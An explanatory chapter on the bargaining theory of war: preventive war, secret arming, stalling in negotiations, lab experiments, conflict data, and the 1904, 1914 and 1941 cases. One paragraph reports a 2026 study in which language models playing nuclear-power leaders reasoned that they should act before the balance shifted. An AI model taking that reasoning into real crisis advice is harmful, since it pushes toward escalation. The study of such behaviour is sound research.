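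Volatility can restrain governments only if they recognise how little they know. *Certainty and War* (Schub 2016) describes two presidents who sidelined their diplomats and were too sure of their information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy relied on confident CIA estimates about a popular uprising in Cuba. Before the Iraq War in 2003, President Bush relied on confident Pentagon estimates about stability after Saddam Hussein. In both cases, the sidelined diplomats were less certain before the fighting began. A leader who is too sure about a future power shift could likewise treat a possible loss as inevitable and attack to prevent it.

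## What happens when a rival may be arming in secret

In most of the models so far, power shifts whether or not anybody wants it to, for example when one side's economy grows faster or a random shock strengthens a rebel group. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make.

A threat of attack can deter a government from building a new weapon, because the government can choose not to build it. A country threatened over its economic growth can do little to satisfy its neighbour, short of ruining its own economy. But a government may also be able to build a weapon in secret, while economic growth is much harder to hide.

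### When the rival can see everything

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and value both equally. B makes the offers, and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Unlike in the earlier two-period example, a war settles only that day's prize. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, but it can spend 0.1 today on a weapons programme that raises its chance to 0.7 tomorrow. If B attacks today, the programme fails.

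If A doesn't arm, B offers it 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 each day and keeps 0.8. If A arms and B does nothing, B will have to offer 0.6 tomorrow. A would give up 0.1 to gain 0.4, and B would lose 0.4.

Attacking today gives B 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 instead of 0.8, so B loses 0.2 today but avoids losing 0.4 tomorrow. B will therefore attack if it sees A arming. A knows this and doesn't spend 0.1 on weapons it would never get to use, so there is peace.

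If A's chance of winning a war were going to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and A could not prevent it, B would attack.

B's threat to attack works only when the shift is big enough to be worth preventing. If the weapons raised A's chance only to 0.45, B would lose 0.15 tomorrow by doing nothing and 0.2 today by attacking. A would arm openly, and B would offer A better terms.

More generally, let g be A's gain from having the weapons tomorrow, discounted if A values tomorrow less than today. Let k be the price of the weapons, and let c = c_A + c_B be the combined cost of war. Debs and Monteiro show that there is peace if g is less than k, because the weapons aren't worth buying, or if g is less than c, because preventing them isn't worth a war. When g is larger than both, peace depends on whether B would notice A arming.

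### When arming may go unseen

Now suppose B's spies miss a weapons programme with probability u. Debs and Monteiro assume that there are no false alarms, so B never sees a programme that doesn't exist. If B attacks only when it sees one, A gets its weapons with probability u. The threat still deters A as long as

u × g ≤ k

In the example, u can therefore be at most 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, so B has to detect at least three in four programmes.

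Suppose B catches only half of them. If B attacked only on evidence, A would gain 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average by arming, so it would arm. If A always armed, B would attack even after finding nothing. If B always attacked, A wouldn't bother to arm. And if A never armed, B would have no reason to attack. Neither side can settle on one course of action without giving the other a reason to change its own, so in equilibrium both act unpredictably:

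chance that A arms = c ÷ [(1 − u) × c + u × g]

chance that B holds off after seeing nothing = k ÷ (u × g)

With these numbers, A arms two-thirds of the time. B catches A and attacks in half of those cases, or a third of all cases. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, B sees nothing, and A is as likely to be arming as not. B then loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average by doing nothing, the same as it loses by attacking. B attacks in half of these cases. War therefore occurs two-thirds of the time, and in a quarter of those wars, A wasn't arming.

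| Chance that B detects a programme | Chance that A arms | Chance of war | Share of wars in which A wasn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better intelligence makes both war and mistaken war less likely. But in this example, most of the benefit comes all at once, when detection becomes good enough to deter A. Below that level, A arms more often as B's spies improve, because a clean report from better spies reassures B more. A can therefore arm more often before B becomes suspicious enough to attack despite a clean report.

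On average, A gains nothing from being able to hide. At every level of detection in the table, A gets 0.4 over the two days, the same as if B could see everything. B gets 1.4 when it catches too few programmes and 1.6 when it catches enough. A would therefore lose nothing on average by opening its laboratories, but it may find it hard to prove that it has no others.

### Why more effective strikes hit more unarmed states

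In an online appendix, Debs and Monteiro extend the model to rivals who face this problem repeatedly. A successful programme strengthens A permanently. A preventive war destroys the current programme and stops A from starting another for N more rounds. They call N the war's effectiveness.

Let Δ be the permanent increase in A's chance of winning, with δ again the discount factor. A strike is cheap enough to be tempting when

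δ × Δ > c × (1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ^(N+1))

The right side is the cost of war spread over the rounds that the strike protects. A strike that holds A back for longer costs B less per round.

Suppose the weapons would raise A's chance of winning a war by 0.2 and cost 0.1, war again costs each side 0.1, and B detects one programme in five. Suppose also that a round lasts about seven years, with a discount factor of δ = 0.7.

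| Rounds for which a strike prevents new programmes (N) | Chance that A arms | Chance of war each round | Share of wars in which A wasn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 77% | 32% |
| 2 | 41% | 75% | 57% |
| 5 | 26% | 75% | 72% |

More effective strikes make A less willing to arm, so wars become slightly rarer, but a larger share of them are mistakes. B needs less suspicion to justify a strike that will keep A weak for 35 years than one that will keep it weak for seven. In all three rows, B attacks after 73 percent of clean reports, and as A arms less often, more of those attacks hit a state with no programme. If a strike destroyed only the current programme and A could start again in the next round, B wouldn't think attacking worthwhile, so A would arm and there would be no war.

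B could also persuade A not to arm by offering it a larger share of the prize than it could get by fighting. In this example, A would need an extra 0.11 of the prize every round. B would give up at most 0.08 if a strike's effect lasted one round, and at most 0.05 if it lasted five, because B could instead disarm A by force and give it nothing extra. Debs and Monteiro find that such a deal can be impossible even when both sides are very patient. Patience makes future concessions more valuable to A, but it also makes the weapons more valuable, so A may demand more.

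The model has no false alarms, which makes these results starker than they might be in practice. Every mistaken war in the model starts after B has looked for a programme and found nothing. Real governments usually have some ambiguous evidence, as in the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Debs and Monteiro use as an illustration.

### Stalling at the negotiating table

A state that needs time to grow stronger can also drag out negotiations. Dong (2025), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations*, explains why rivals sometimes tolerate this and sometimes attack. In the model, talks often run late for innocent reasons, such as illness, bad communications or a slow bureaucracy, and the other side can't always tell these delays from deliberate ones.

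A is either rising, meaning that it will become stronger if the talks are delayed, or static. If A is static, it dislikes the present terms, so it wants to settle quickly. The talks may be delayed even if A doesn't stall. After a delay, B chooses whether to attack or wait.

In a 2023 draft, Dong illustrates the model with a 45 percent chance of an unavoidable delay. War is worth 0.5 to B. If B waits, it keeps 0.7 for now. Later it can get 0.65 from a static A but only 0.2 from a rising one, if we suppose that war will eventually be worth 0.8 to a rising A. The later stage counts for 80 percent of the total, so waiting is worth 0.66 to B if A is static and 0.30 if A is rising. B should attack if it thinks A is more than 44 percent likely to be rising.

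Suppose B starts out thinking that this chance is 20 percent. A rising A always stalls, while a static A is late only 45 percent of the time, so a delay raises B's estimate to

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 36 percent

B waits, and a rising A completes its rise in peace. If B could see why the talks were delayed, a rising A wouldn't stall, because stalling would reveal that it was rising and risk an attack. It could rise only if an unavoidable delay gave it time.

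But if B starts at 35 percent, the same calculation gives 54 percent, and B attacks after any delay. If B knew that a delay was unavoidable, it would tolerate it, since 35 percent is below the cutoff. Hiding the reason for a delay therefore helps keep the peace when B is trusting but causes war when B is moderately suspicious. If B starts above 44 percent, it attacks after a delay whether or not it knows the reason.

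Even a rival that starts out trusting may eventually attack. In a longer version of the model, a rising A has some chance, say 10 percent, of completing its rise in each round, and both sides would see it do so. Suppose the probability of a delay without a visible rise is 0.9 if A is rising and 0.45 if it isn't. Each such delay then doubles the odds that A is rising, so an estimate that starts at 10 percent goes to 18, then 31, then 47. If B attacks above 40 percent, it will tolerate two delays and attack after the third, by which time a rising A has had only a 27 percent chance of finishing. But a further delay without a visible rise would reassure B if innocent delays were very common or a rising state would normally have finished by now.

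Dong applies the model to two negotiations involving Japan. In January 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given it control over important functions of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, said his health allowed only three meetings a week, and he had his staff spend an hour of each three-hour meeting serving tea and cigarettes. He also insisted on consulting the president. China also leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. By May both were objecting, and Japan dropped the harshest terms. Some Japanese officers had wanted to use force, but the government had not expected China's position to improve.

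In the talks before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia took 52 days to make its first counter-proposal and six weeks to make its second. Its diplomats attributed the delays to the emperor's holiday, the empress's illness, and the need to consult the viceroy in the Far East. By January 1904 Japan's leaders agreed that Russia was stalling while it built up its forces, and they went to war in February.

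The 1904 case fits the model less well than the 1915 one, because Japan had plenty of other evidence that Russia was growing stronger. Russia was still building railways to the region, and its troops had stayed in Manchuria. Japan's foreign minister complained about deliberate delay as early as September 1903, so Japan waited for months after it first became suspicious. The delays probably confirmed a fear that Japan already had.

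### When learning prolongs a war

A war that began with a disagreement about strength can end once fighting has brought the two sides' estimates together. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, adds that the opponents also learn from the offers they make and reject.

Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combine private information and shifting power in one model and find that learning can also keep a war going. The earlier two-period example, in which A made the offers and the winner of a war kept both prizes, shows how this might happen. B had a 0.8 chance of winning today, which made war worth 1.5 to B. Suppose B doesn't know whether A will grow stronger. If A does, B's chance falls to 0.3 and peace is worth at most 1.2 to B. If A doesn't, B's chance stays at 0.8 and peace is worth up to 1.7.

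| B's estimate of the chance that A will grow | Peace is worth at most | Can B accept a settlement? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | Yes |
| 40% | 1.5 | Just |
| 60% | 1.4 | No |

Suppose the two are already fighting and A's factories turn out weapons faster than B had thought possible. B's estimate of the chance that A is arming in secret rises from 20 percent to 60 percent. B now understands A better, so it no longer wants to settle. If the fighting had shown that A had nothing in reserve, B would have become more willing to make peace.

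Wolford and colleagues also find that wars can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last. This could be because rivals who are reassured by what they learn about each other settle early, so the wars that continue are those in which one side has learned to fear the other. A state's war aims can also grow as it becomes more convinced that its opponent will become unacceptably strong. Reiter similarly argues in *How Wars End* that a state that doesn't trust its enemy to keep a peace settlement may refuse limited terms and pursue absolute victory.

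### How beliefs and commitment work together

David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, objects that they turn a commitment problem into a problem of private information. He adds that the American government in 2003 was convinced that Iraq had weapons programmes, so uncertainty can't explain what it did. This is a fair criticism of the example, because a government that is certain of something false has in effect had a false alarm, and the model doesn't include false alarms.

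The objection is only half right about the model, though, because war requires both that A can't commit to not arming and that B can't see all of A's programmes. Suppose B detects half of A's programmes and war follows two-thirds of the time. The chance of war would fall to zero if A could bind itself not to arm, because B would no longer have to fear a hidden programme. It would also fall to zero if B could see every programme, because the threat of attack would be enough to deter A from arming.

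In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, neither side chose the shift in power, and uncertainty made war less likely. But when A can choose to shift power by arming, B's uncertainty about whether A is doing so weakens the threat of attack that would have deterred A. A then has a reason to arm, and B has a reason to attack even when A has not armed.

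## What experiments and conflict data show

Experiments support the commitment problem explanation fairly well, and records of past conflicts support it more weakly. Neither provides much evidence on whether disagreement over strength causes wars. In a laboratory, researchers can fix each player's chance of winning, announce exactly how it will change, and see who fights, but the players fight only over small sums of money. Records of past conflicts involve real governments, but nobody knows exactly how strong those governments were, let alone how strong they thought they were.

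### Bargaining games with a power shift

In Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War*, players acted as leaders of two countries, A and B, dividing a prize of 10 points. In the first stage the countries were equally strong, so a war gave each of them 5 points minus the cost of fighting. In the second stage A was stronger, and a war gave A 7 points and B 3, again minus costs. A proposed a division in the first stage, and B could accept it or fight. If B accepted, A confirmed a division in the second stage, and B chose again. Players met a new opponent after every round and earned 50 cents a point in 9 randomly chosen rounds out of 17.

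In some rounds the computer held A to its first proposal, and in others A could ask for more. Some players knew that their opponent's cost of war was 2 points, while others knew only that it was between 0 and 4. The models make these predictions:

| | Costs are public | Costs are private |
|---|---|---|
| A must keep to its first proposal | Peace | Some risk of war |
| A can change its demand | War | War |

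If A can change its demand, it will ask for 9 points in the second stage, because fighting is then worth only 1 to B. B can get 3 by fighting at once, so it does. If A has to keep its word, it can offer B 3 points at the start, and B has no reason to fight.

Quek found that shifting power sharply raised conflict, and that private information made no significant difference once power was shifting. But the models predict war in both shifting-power conditions, so this is weak evidence that private information matters less than shifting power in general. The design also gave private information little chance to cause a war when power did not shift. If A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, A does best by demanding 6 or 7 points. B's cost was actually 2, so a B that cared only about points would have accepted either demand.

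Peace is also harder to reach in this game than in the two-period example, where A could hand over all of today's prize. Here nobody receives anything until the second stage, so A can't compensate B in advance, and even a small shift in power should lead to war.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley used a game in which A could pay in advance. In 2009, 72 students played in pairs, dividing a prize worth $1 in each round. A's chance of winning a war was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 after that. War cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took the whole prize in every later round. After each round, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing for half of the students and a 30 percent chance for the other half.

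A game with a 70 percent chance of continuing lasts 3.33 rounds on average. Fighting in the first round is therefore worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 to B. Even if A gives B all of the first prize, peace is worth only 1.56, so B should always fight. With a 30 percent chance of continuing, war is worth 0.80 to B and peace can be worth up to 1.07, so A can avoid war by offering B at least 0.73 of the first prize.

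Each student played 11 opponents and then played all of them again. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer.

| Offers to B | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.5, second time through | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 35% | 61% |

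Students became more willing to fight when a bad future was more likely, though only after some practice. In the second half, the difference across all offers is only suggestive, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08. For offers of at least 0.7, it is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

The model did much worse at predicting how often the players would fight. It implies that every offer should fail in games likely to continue. In games likely to end soon, A should make an acceptable offer, but about half of the offers failed, partly because A offered too little. The average offer in those games was 0.56 the first time through and 0.63 the second, but B needed 0.73. So much of the fighting happened because A misjudged what B would accept, even though both players knew all the odds and payoffs.

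Tingley varied how much the future mattered and kept the size of the shift the same. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a foreseen shift is more dangerous when people give the future more weight, as in Krainin's model. It can't show how large a shift has to be for bargaining to fail.

### What small stakes can show about states

Rejecting an offer in Tingley's game cost 20 cents, a small price for punishing somebody who seems greedy. A leader who expects war to destroy cities has a much stronger reason to accept a poor deal. Quek argues, by contrast, that the experiments may understate the problem because people would trust each other less if their lives depended on it. Both effects are plausible, so the share of students who fight is almost no guide to how often states will. Comparing two groups who played for the same stakes is more useful, since it shows that people respond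 to a foreseen shift in power without any training in the theory.

Quek also argues that the models' predictions apply to all decision-makers, so it shouldn't matter that the players aren't national leaders. That is a fair reason to test the models on students, but governments may behave differently because they decide in committees, take weeks and have staff to work out the consequences. These conditions might bring their decisions closer to the models' predictions, as practice did with the students, or they might add other problems, such as advisers who hide bad news.

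A more serious limitation is that the experimenter told the players the odds. Nobody could be wrong about who was stronger, so the games don't test mutual optimism. Even in Quek's game, the private information was about the cost of fighting, and both players still knew how a war would split the prize.

### How people react to a rising rival

Public opinion can push leaders towards war or hold them back, so it matters whether ordinary people share the fears in the models. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked 1,372 Americans about an imaginary island divided between the United States and another country. The other country would become either slightly or much more powerful, and it wanted to take over a small part of the American side. Respondents chose whether to accept this. Some also read that both countries would publicly agree to the new division.

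People were most likely to reject the proposal when the rival was going to become much more powerful and there was no public agreement, which fits the models. But a public agreement removed the effect of the large shift. That doesn't fit the models, in which a promise that nobody can enforce has no effect. Tingley thinks many people value consistency and expect others to keep their word. It is harder to rely on a rival's word when running a country that might be invaded than when answering an online survey.

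Respondents also explained their answers in their own words, and a computer model sorted the explanations into topics. The most common topic was that the United States should use its strength while it still had it. Other respondents worried that the rival would ask for more later, or that giving way would look weak. But many wrote mainly about the deaths and expense a war would bring, or looked for another way out, such as diplomacy or selling the island.

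A second survey gave 1,388 Americans a scenario in which the United States had become stronger. Support for demanding more land was highest after a large gain in power with no earlier agreement, but most respondents didn't want to take advantage of the gain. Respondents also read that many Americans were unhappy with the existing border. In a separate experiment without that statement, support for changing the border disappeared.

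In the models, a rising state demands whatever its new strength can get. If the rising state's public is usually content with the old border, a declining state may have less to fear than it does in the models. But the declining state can't count on that. Americans were more aggressive when they imagined their own country in decline, so people may see a danger in a rival's growth that they don't see in their own.

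In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In every game about a power transition, Payne found the models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. The prompts encouraged this, and a Claude model playing the rising power wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". In theoretical models of the commitment problem, a rising power would rather wait, so some of this reasoning came from the scenario and not from the logic of preventive war. The language models had presumably also learned from extensive writing about that logic. The games show how three language models reason under particular prompts, and they are not evidence of how governments decide.

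### Looking for power shifts in two centuries of conflict

The simplest historical test is to see whether conflict is more common just before the balance of power changes. *Commitment Problems*, an online teaching chapter, does this for pairs of countries between 1816 and 2010. It includes only pairs that could plausibly have fought, either because they were close together or because at least one was a major power. It measures strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, a standard score that combines indicators such as urban population and iron and steel production. The size of a shift is

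1 − (A's score now × B's score next year) ÷ (A's score next year × B's score now)

If the fraction is greater than one, the researcher inverts it, so the result is always between 0 and 1 and doesn't show which side gained. If A's score rises by 10 percent and B's stays the same, the shift is 0.09. The average in the data is about 0.08 and the median is 0.05.

Countries were more likely to start a militarised dispute in the year before a larger shift in power. Many of these disputes fell well short of war. The relationship is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

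That is less damaging to the theory than it seems, because most of these shifts are too small to create a commitment problem. Suppose two countries start with equal scores, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined score. An average shift would then raise one side's chance from 50 to 52 percent. In Powell's calculation, a shift would have to be permanent and exceed 11 percentage points to cause a war that destroyed a tenth of everything. The theory therefore predicts no effect in most years and a large one in a few, but the analysis estimates a single relationship for all years. A measure of one year's change would also miss the slow shifts that Krainin showed can be dangerous if they last.

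The small effect that does appear may also have other explanations. A dispute that begins this year might lead both countries to expand their armies, which would raise their scores next year, so the dispute would be causing the shift. An approaching shift might also cause conflict by making rivals disagree about their strength, even if neither side fears the future.

A bigger problem is that leaders in 1880 couldn't know the scores for 1881. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) instead linked attacks to a statistical model's forecasts of the target's future chance of winning.

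This is a better test because it uses a forecast instead of what later happened, and because it has a direction, so it can show whether the state that is losing ground is the one that attacks. Bell and Johnson's result and Bas and Schub's test of their model of uncertain shifts both support the commitment-problem explanation. But a statistical forecast is a stand-in for what leaders thought. A model fitted to industrial and military data wouldn't have captured how frightened the German government was of Russia before 1914.

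### Are equal rivals more likely to fight?

Researchers who test the effects of diverging beliefs usually start from the balance of power, because they can estimate it but can't see what each government privately believed. Reed, for example, found that rivals of nearly equal power fight more because they know less about each other.

Reed inferred the uncertainty in that study from how evenly matched the states were, not from a record of two governments' estimates. Equal rivals might fight more often for other reasons. Organski's power transition theory, for example, predicts more wars near parity without requiring any disagreement about strength, so a link between equality and conflict would fit both explanations.

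It isn't clear that the balance of power between two countries affects how likely they are to have a dispute. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on whether disputes are more likely between equals or when one side is much stronger. It attributes part of the disagreement to studies that ignore distance. Armies get weaker the further they are from home, so two countries with equal forces may be far from equal where they would fight.

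### How badly researchers measure strength

All of these studies need a measure of relative capability. The usual one is the capability ratio, which is one state's share of the two states' combined index scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting who comes out ahead in militarised disputes. Some of the index's components are part of the problem. For example, iron and steel production is zero in more than half of the data, and it can't be used to distinguish between two countries that both produce none.

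Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same raw data into a Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which is about ten times better than the ratio at predicting how disputes turn out. So the data did contain useful information about strength, but the formula used in decades of research discarded most of it.

A poor measure usually makes a real effect look smaller. If half the variation in a measured power shift is random error, a simple regression will find only about half the true effect. The problem is worse in studies of change. If a country's strength moves by 2 percent in a year but the error in its score is 5 percent, most of the measured change is noise. This is another reason to give little weight to the negligible effect in *Commitment Problems*.

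Better measurement can also reverse a result, as it did when Carroll and Kenkel used their score to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, they found that conflict was most likely when the stronger state had the smaller share of the benefits. In the basic bargaining model, the rival should give way to such a state before any fighting starts. The finding suggests where crises will arise, but it doesn't explain why the rivals fail to settle them.

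The new score still doesn't measure beliefs. A computer model trained on the outcomes of many disputes may estimate who was likely to win more accurately than the governments involved did. That makes the score a good guide to p, the true chance of winning, but mutual optimism depends on how far the estimates of both sides' leaders were from p and in which direction.

There may also be a limit to how well any measure could predict the outcomes of disputes. If both governments can see who would win, they have a good reason to settle before the argument becomes a dispute, so the disputes that occur would be the ones whose outcomes were hardest to predict.

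### If uncertainty causes war, can anyone predict it?

Erik Gartzke takes this idea further in *War Is in the Error Term*, whose title refers to the part of a statistical model that contains everything the model can't explain. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who adjusts for wind and distance, and so misses only because of things he couldn't have allowed for. A government likewise accounts for everything it knows about its rival when it makes an offer, so facts that both sides can see change the terms of the settlement. War happens when the offer is too low because the government didn't know something that would have led it to offer more.

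A researcher who has only the information that the government had can't predict war any better than the government could. Gartzke concludes that researchers can identify the countries that might fight and may learn to predict crises quite well, but may do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars. Share prices are similarly hard to predict because they already reflect what investors know, so only surprises move them.

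Gartzke illustrates the argument with two states, A and B, that have equal chances of winning a war over $100. War would cost A $20. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $50, and only B knows it. A does best by demanding $65, and B fights if its cost is below $15. There is a 30 percent chance of that, and only B can tell in advance whether it will fight.

Researchers could still predict how often rivals fight if they could measure how uncertain A was. If B's cost could only be between zero and $25, A would demand $52.50, and the chance of war would fall to 10 percent. Researchers could then predict that rivals in the earlier example would fight three times as often as rivals in this one, even though they couldn't say which ones would fight. Gartzke goes too far in claiming that A's best demand suits the average opponent and makes war and peace equally likely. In the earlier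 example that demand would be $75, which would give A less on average than $65 does. Gartzke's argument is a much better reason to doubt explanations of single wars than to give up on comparing large groups of cases.

It also assumes that governments are right on average. Lebow's findings on miscalculation and Schub's on overconfident leaders suggest that governments instead repeat the same kind of mistake. If so, anything that makes that mistake more likely will help to predict war.

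Neither study shows how much overconfidence contributes to war. Lebow studied cases in which somebody used force, and leaders may miscalculate just as often in crises that end peacefully. Miscalculation also prevents a settlement only when the two sides' estimates are too optimistic in total. Suppose the true odds are even, each side gives itself a 65 percent chance of winning, and war would cost each side 0.1. Their estimates add up to 1.3, which exceeds 1 by more than the combined cost of 0.2, so there is no deal. If both are equally wrong but agree that A has the 65 percent chance, their estimates add up to 1 and they can settle. To test mutual optimism, researchers would need both governments' estimates in each of many crises, including those that didn't lead to war as well as those that did.

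The error-term argument applies much less to foreseen shifts in power. If two rivals agree about how their strength will change, they aren't hiding anything a researcher would need. A researcher who could reconstruct their forecasts and the costs of war could use Powell's condition to predict which rivals would fight. In principle, evidence of commitment problems should therefore be easier to find than evidence of disagreement, which may partly explain why the evidence for commitment problems looks better.

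Gartzke doubts that commitment problems cause many wars. If B attacks because it can't trust A's future promises, B seems to have no reason to stop, since A's promises are no more credible halfway through the war. Such wars should go on until one side can't continue. Governments would foresee this and settle instead, except in extreme cases. Gartzke points to civil wars, where commitment problems seem more common and more wars are fought until one side can't continue.

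In Powell's model, too, the prospect of a ruinous war discourages preventive attacks. But fighting can solve a commitment problem without destroying either side. If A's future strength depends on a single weapons programme, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, B can stop fighting once it has destroyed the programme. If A were getting stronger because its whole economy was growing, B would find the cause of the shift much harder to remove.

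## How the explanations fit past wars

Individual wars can provide evidence, missing from the large datasets, of what leaders thought they could win and what they feared. This evidence can show whether leaders held the beliefs that the models require. But a few famous cases can't establish how often each mechanism operates, especially as scholars tend to choose wars that suit their theories.

One way to separate the mechanisms is to ask what would have prevented a war. If the two governments would have settled had they known each other's current strength and willingness to fight, the war depended on disagreement. If the attacker would have stayed at peace had both governments known their relative capability would never change, the war depended on a foreseen shift in power. Some wars seem to have required both conditions.

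### Russia and Japan, 1904

Russia was almost certain it would win, and Japan's chief of staff gave Japan even odds, which left little room for a deal. If Russia put its chances at 90 percent, both sides could find a settlement acceptable only if the combined damage they would suffer from war was worth at least 40 percent of what they were disputing.

The Tsar and his advisers didn't want the Russo-Japanese War. Fearon writes that they saw fighting in Asia as a costly diversion of resources to the wrong theatre. But they made no serious concessions in 1903, because they believed Japan wouldn't dare attack and would have to settle for less. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, understood Japanese capabilities better than the other European powers did. That supports Fearon's view that the Russians were wrong largely because they lacked information, although some of them also held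 the Japanese army in contempt.

Japan's chief of staff gave his country even odds against Russia, but only if it attacked at once. That condition fits the argument of the political scientists Philip Streich and Jack Levy that commitment problems also mattered in the Russo-Japanese War. Russia had already broken a 1902 agreement to withdraw its troops from Manchuria. Once its new railways could carry a large army east, Japan would have had little reason to trust a Russian promise about Korea.

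The expected shift in power could have been enough to cause war even if the two sides had agreed about their strength. In Powell's calculation for patient rivals, where war destroys a tenth of the benefits, Japan would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall permanently from 50 percent to below about 39 percent. But Japan spent months offering compromises, so its leaders seem to have thought some deals were worth having. Russian overconfidence best explains why those offers failed, and the approaching shift best explains why Japan wouldn't keep waiting for a better answer.

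### Germany and Russia, 1914

In 1914 Russia was enlarging its army and improving the railways that would carry it west. According to Jagow's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Kennedy and Doran disagree about whether Russia was really such a threat, but German leaders' beliefs matter more for explaining a preventive war.

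Historians dispute how far this fear drove their decisions. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fritz Fischer and his followers argued that Germany wanted the war and had aims of its own. Konrad Jarausch described Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a calculated risk based on the illusion that the war could stay limited.

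The diplomacy of July 1914 gives some support to Jarausch's description. When Germany's ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia, Bethmann worried that the other powers might see Germany's threats as a bluff and answer with a "counterbluff". Fearon describes how Bethmann concealed how much Germany was backing Austria, because looking like the aggressor would have lost him support among Germany's Social Democrats and in Britain. For the same reason, he avoided asking the British directly what they would do and pretended to go along with their proposals for a peace conference. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, when it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

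The German government does not seem to have known exactly which war it was choosing. But a foreseen shift in power can also make a government more willing to gamble on how its rival will respond. In the earlier example of the risk-return trade-off, A could safely take 0.7 of the strip or try to take 0.9. War was worth 0.5 to A, so A would gamble only if the chance of war was below 50 percent. Suppose A expects its rival to grow stronger and win back 0.1 of the strip after any peaceful settlement. The safe choice is then worth 0.6 and a successful gamble 0.8, while war is still worth 0.5. A would then gamble if the chance of war was below 67 percent. Fear of Russia could have affected German decisions in this way even if Bethmann hoped to avoid a general war.

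European leaders also thought that attacking first was a big advantage. Fearon doubts that this belief was enough to cause the war, since the same leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. The belief could still have made a settlement harder to reach. If each side's cost of war is 0.1 and attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the range of deals that both would keep shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. Fewer threats and mobilisations can then commit both sides to war.

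The evidence for 1914 therefore doesn't favour one mechanism as clearly as Taylor's remark implies. German leaders might have restrained Austria if they had been sure that both Russia and Britain would fight, and they would have had less reason to take the risk if they had expected Russia to stop growing stronger.

### Japan and the United States, 1941

Japanese leaders in 1941 knew that the United States had a much larger economy. They expected the military gap to widen because the United States had begun a huge naval building programme in 1940. In the summer of 1941, it cut off oil exports to Japan, which bought most of its oil from America. Quek, who ran experiments on the effects of shifting power, discusses the Pacific War as a case of a commitment problem.

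This war seems to contradict the usual account of preventive war, in which an established power attacks a rival that is catching up. Japan attacked, even though its economy had been growing quickly. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, explain how a fast-growing country can become militarily weaker. In their model, a leader and a follower compete over a prize while the follower industrialises. The follower's factories need more raw materials than it has, so it imports the rest, and the leader can cut off those imports if there is a war.

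In a simplified version, each unit of industrial output needs one unit of raw materials, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of what the two can produce during a war. The leader has all the raw materials it needs.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 100 | 110 |
| Capacity of the follower's factories | 50 | 80 |
| Follower's own raw materials | 40 | 30 |
| Follower's chance of winning if it can import | 33% | 42% |
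| Follower's chance of winning under a blockade | 29% | 21% |

The follower's industry grows by 60 percent and the leader's by 10 percent, but a blockade would leave most of the follower's new factories idle. The follower is therefore falling behind in wartime output, even though it is catching up in peacetime output. In bargaining models, this makes it the declining state and gives it a reason to attack early.

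The follower's dependence on imports must be growing, and the leader must be able to blockade the follower. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think these two conditions help to explain Japan's attack, as well as Anglo-German rivalry before 1914 and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. They don't claim that import dependence caused any of these wars on its own, and they acknowledge that honour, racial prejudice and overconfidence also influenced the leaders. Their model has only two players, who are rational and want a single prize. Wars of this size are too rare to test the model statistically.

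Decline doesn't fully explain why the weaker side would attack. In the two-period example, a declining state with less than an even chance of winning would never attack if its rival offered it the whole of today's prize. A state that cares a lot about the distant future may still fight, since one year's concessions are small compared with everything it expects to lose later. But a full explanation of Japan's attack on the United States must also include why the United States didn't offer Japan enough to prevent it.

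Bargaining failed partly because the obvious concession was oil, which would have fuelled the Japanese fleet and Japan's war in China. The United States wanted Japan to leave China, but neither side could easily trust the other to keep a bargain. The United States could cut off the oil again after Japan withdrew, and Japan could use resumed exports to build up its reserves and attack later.

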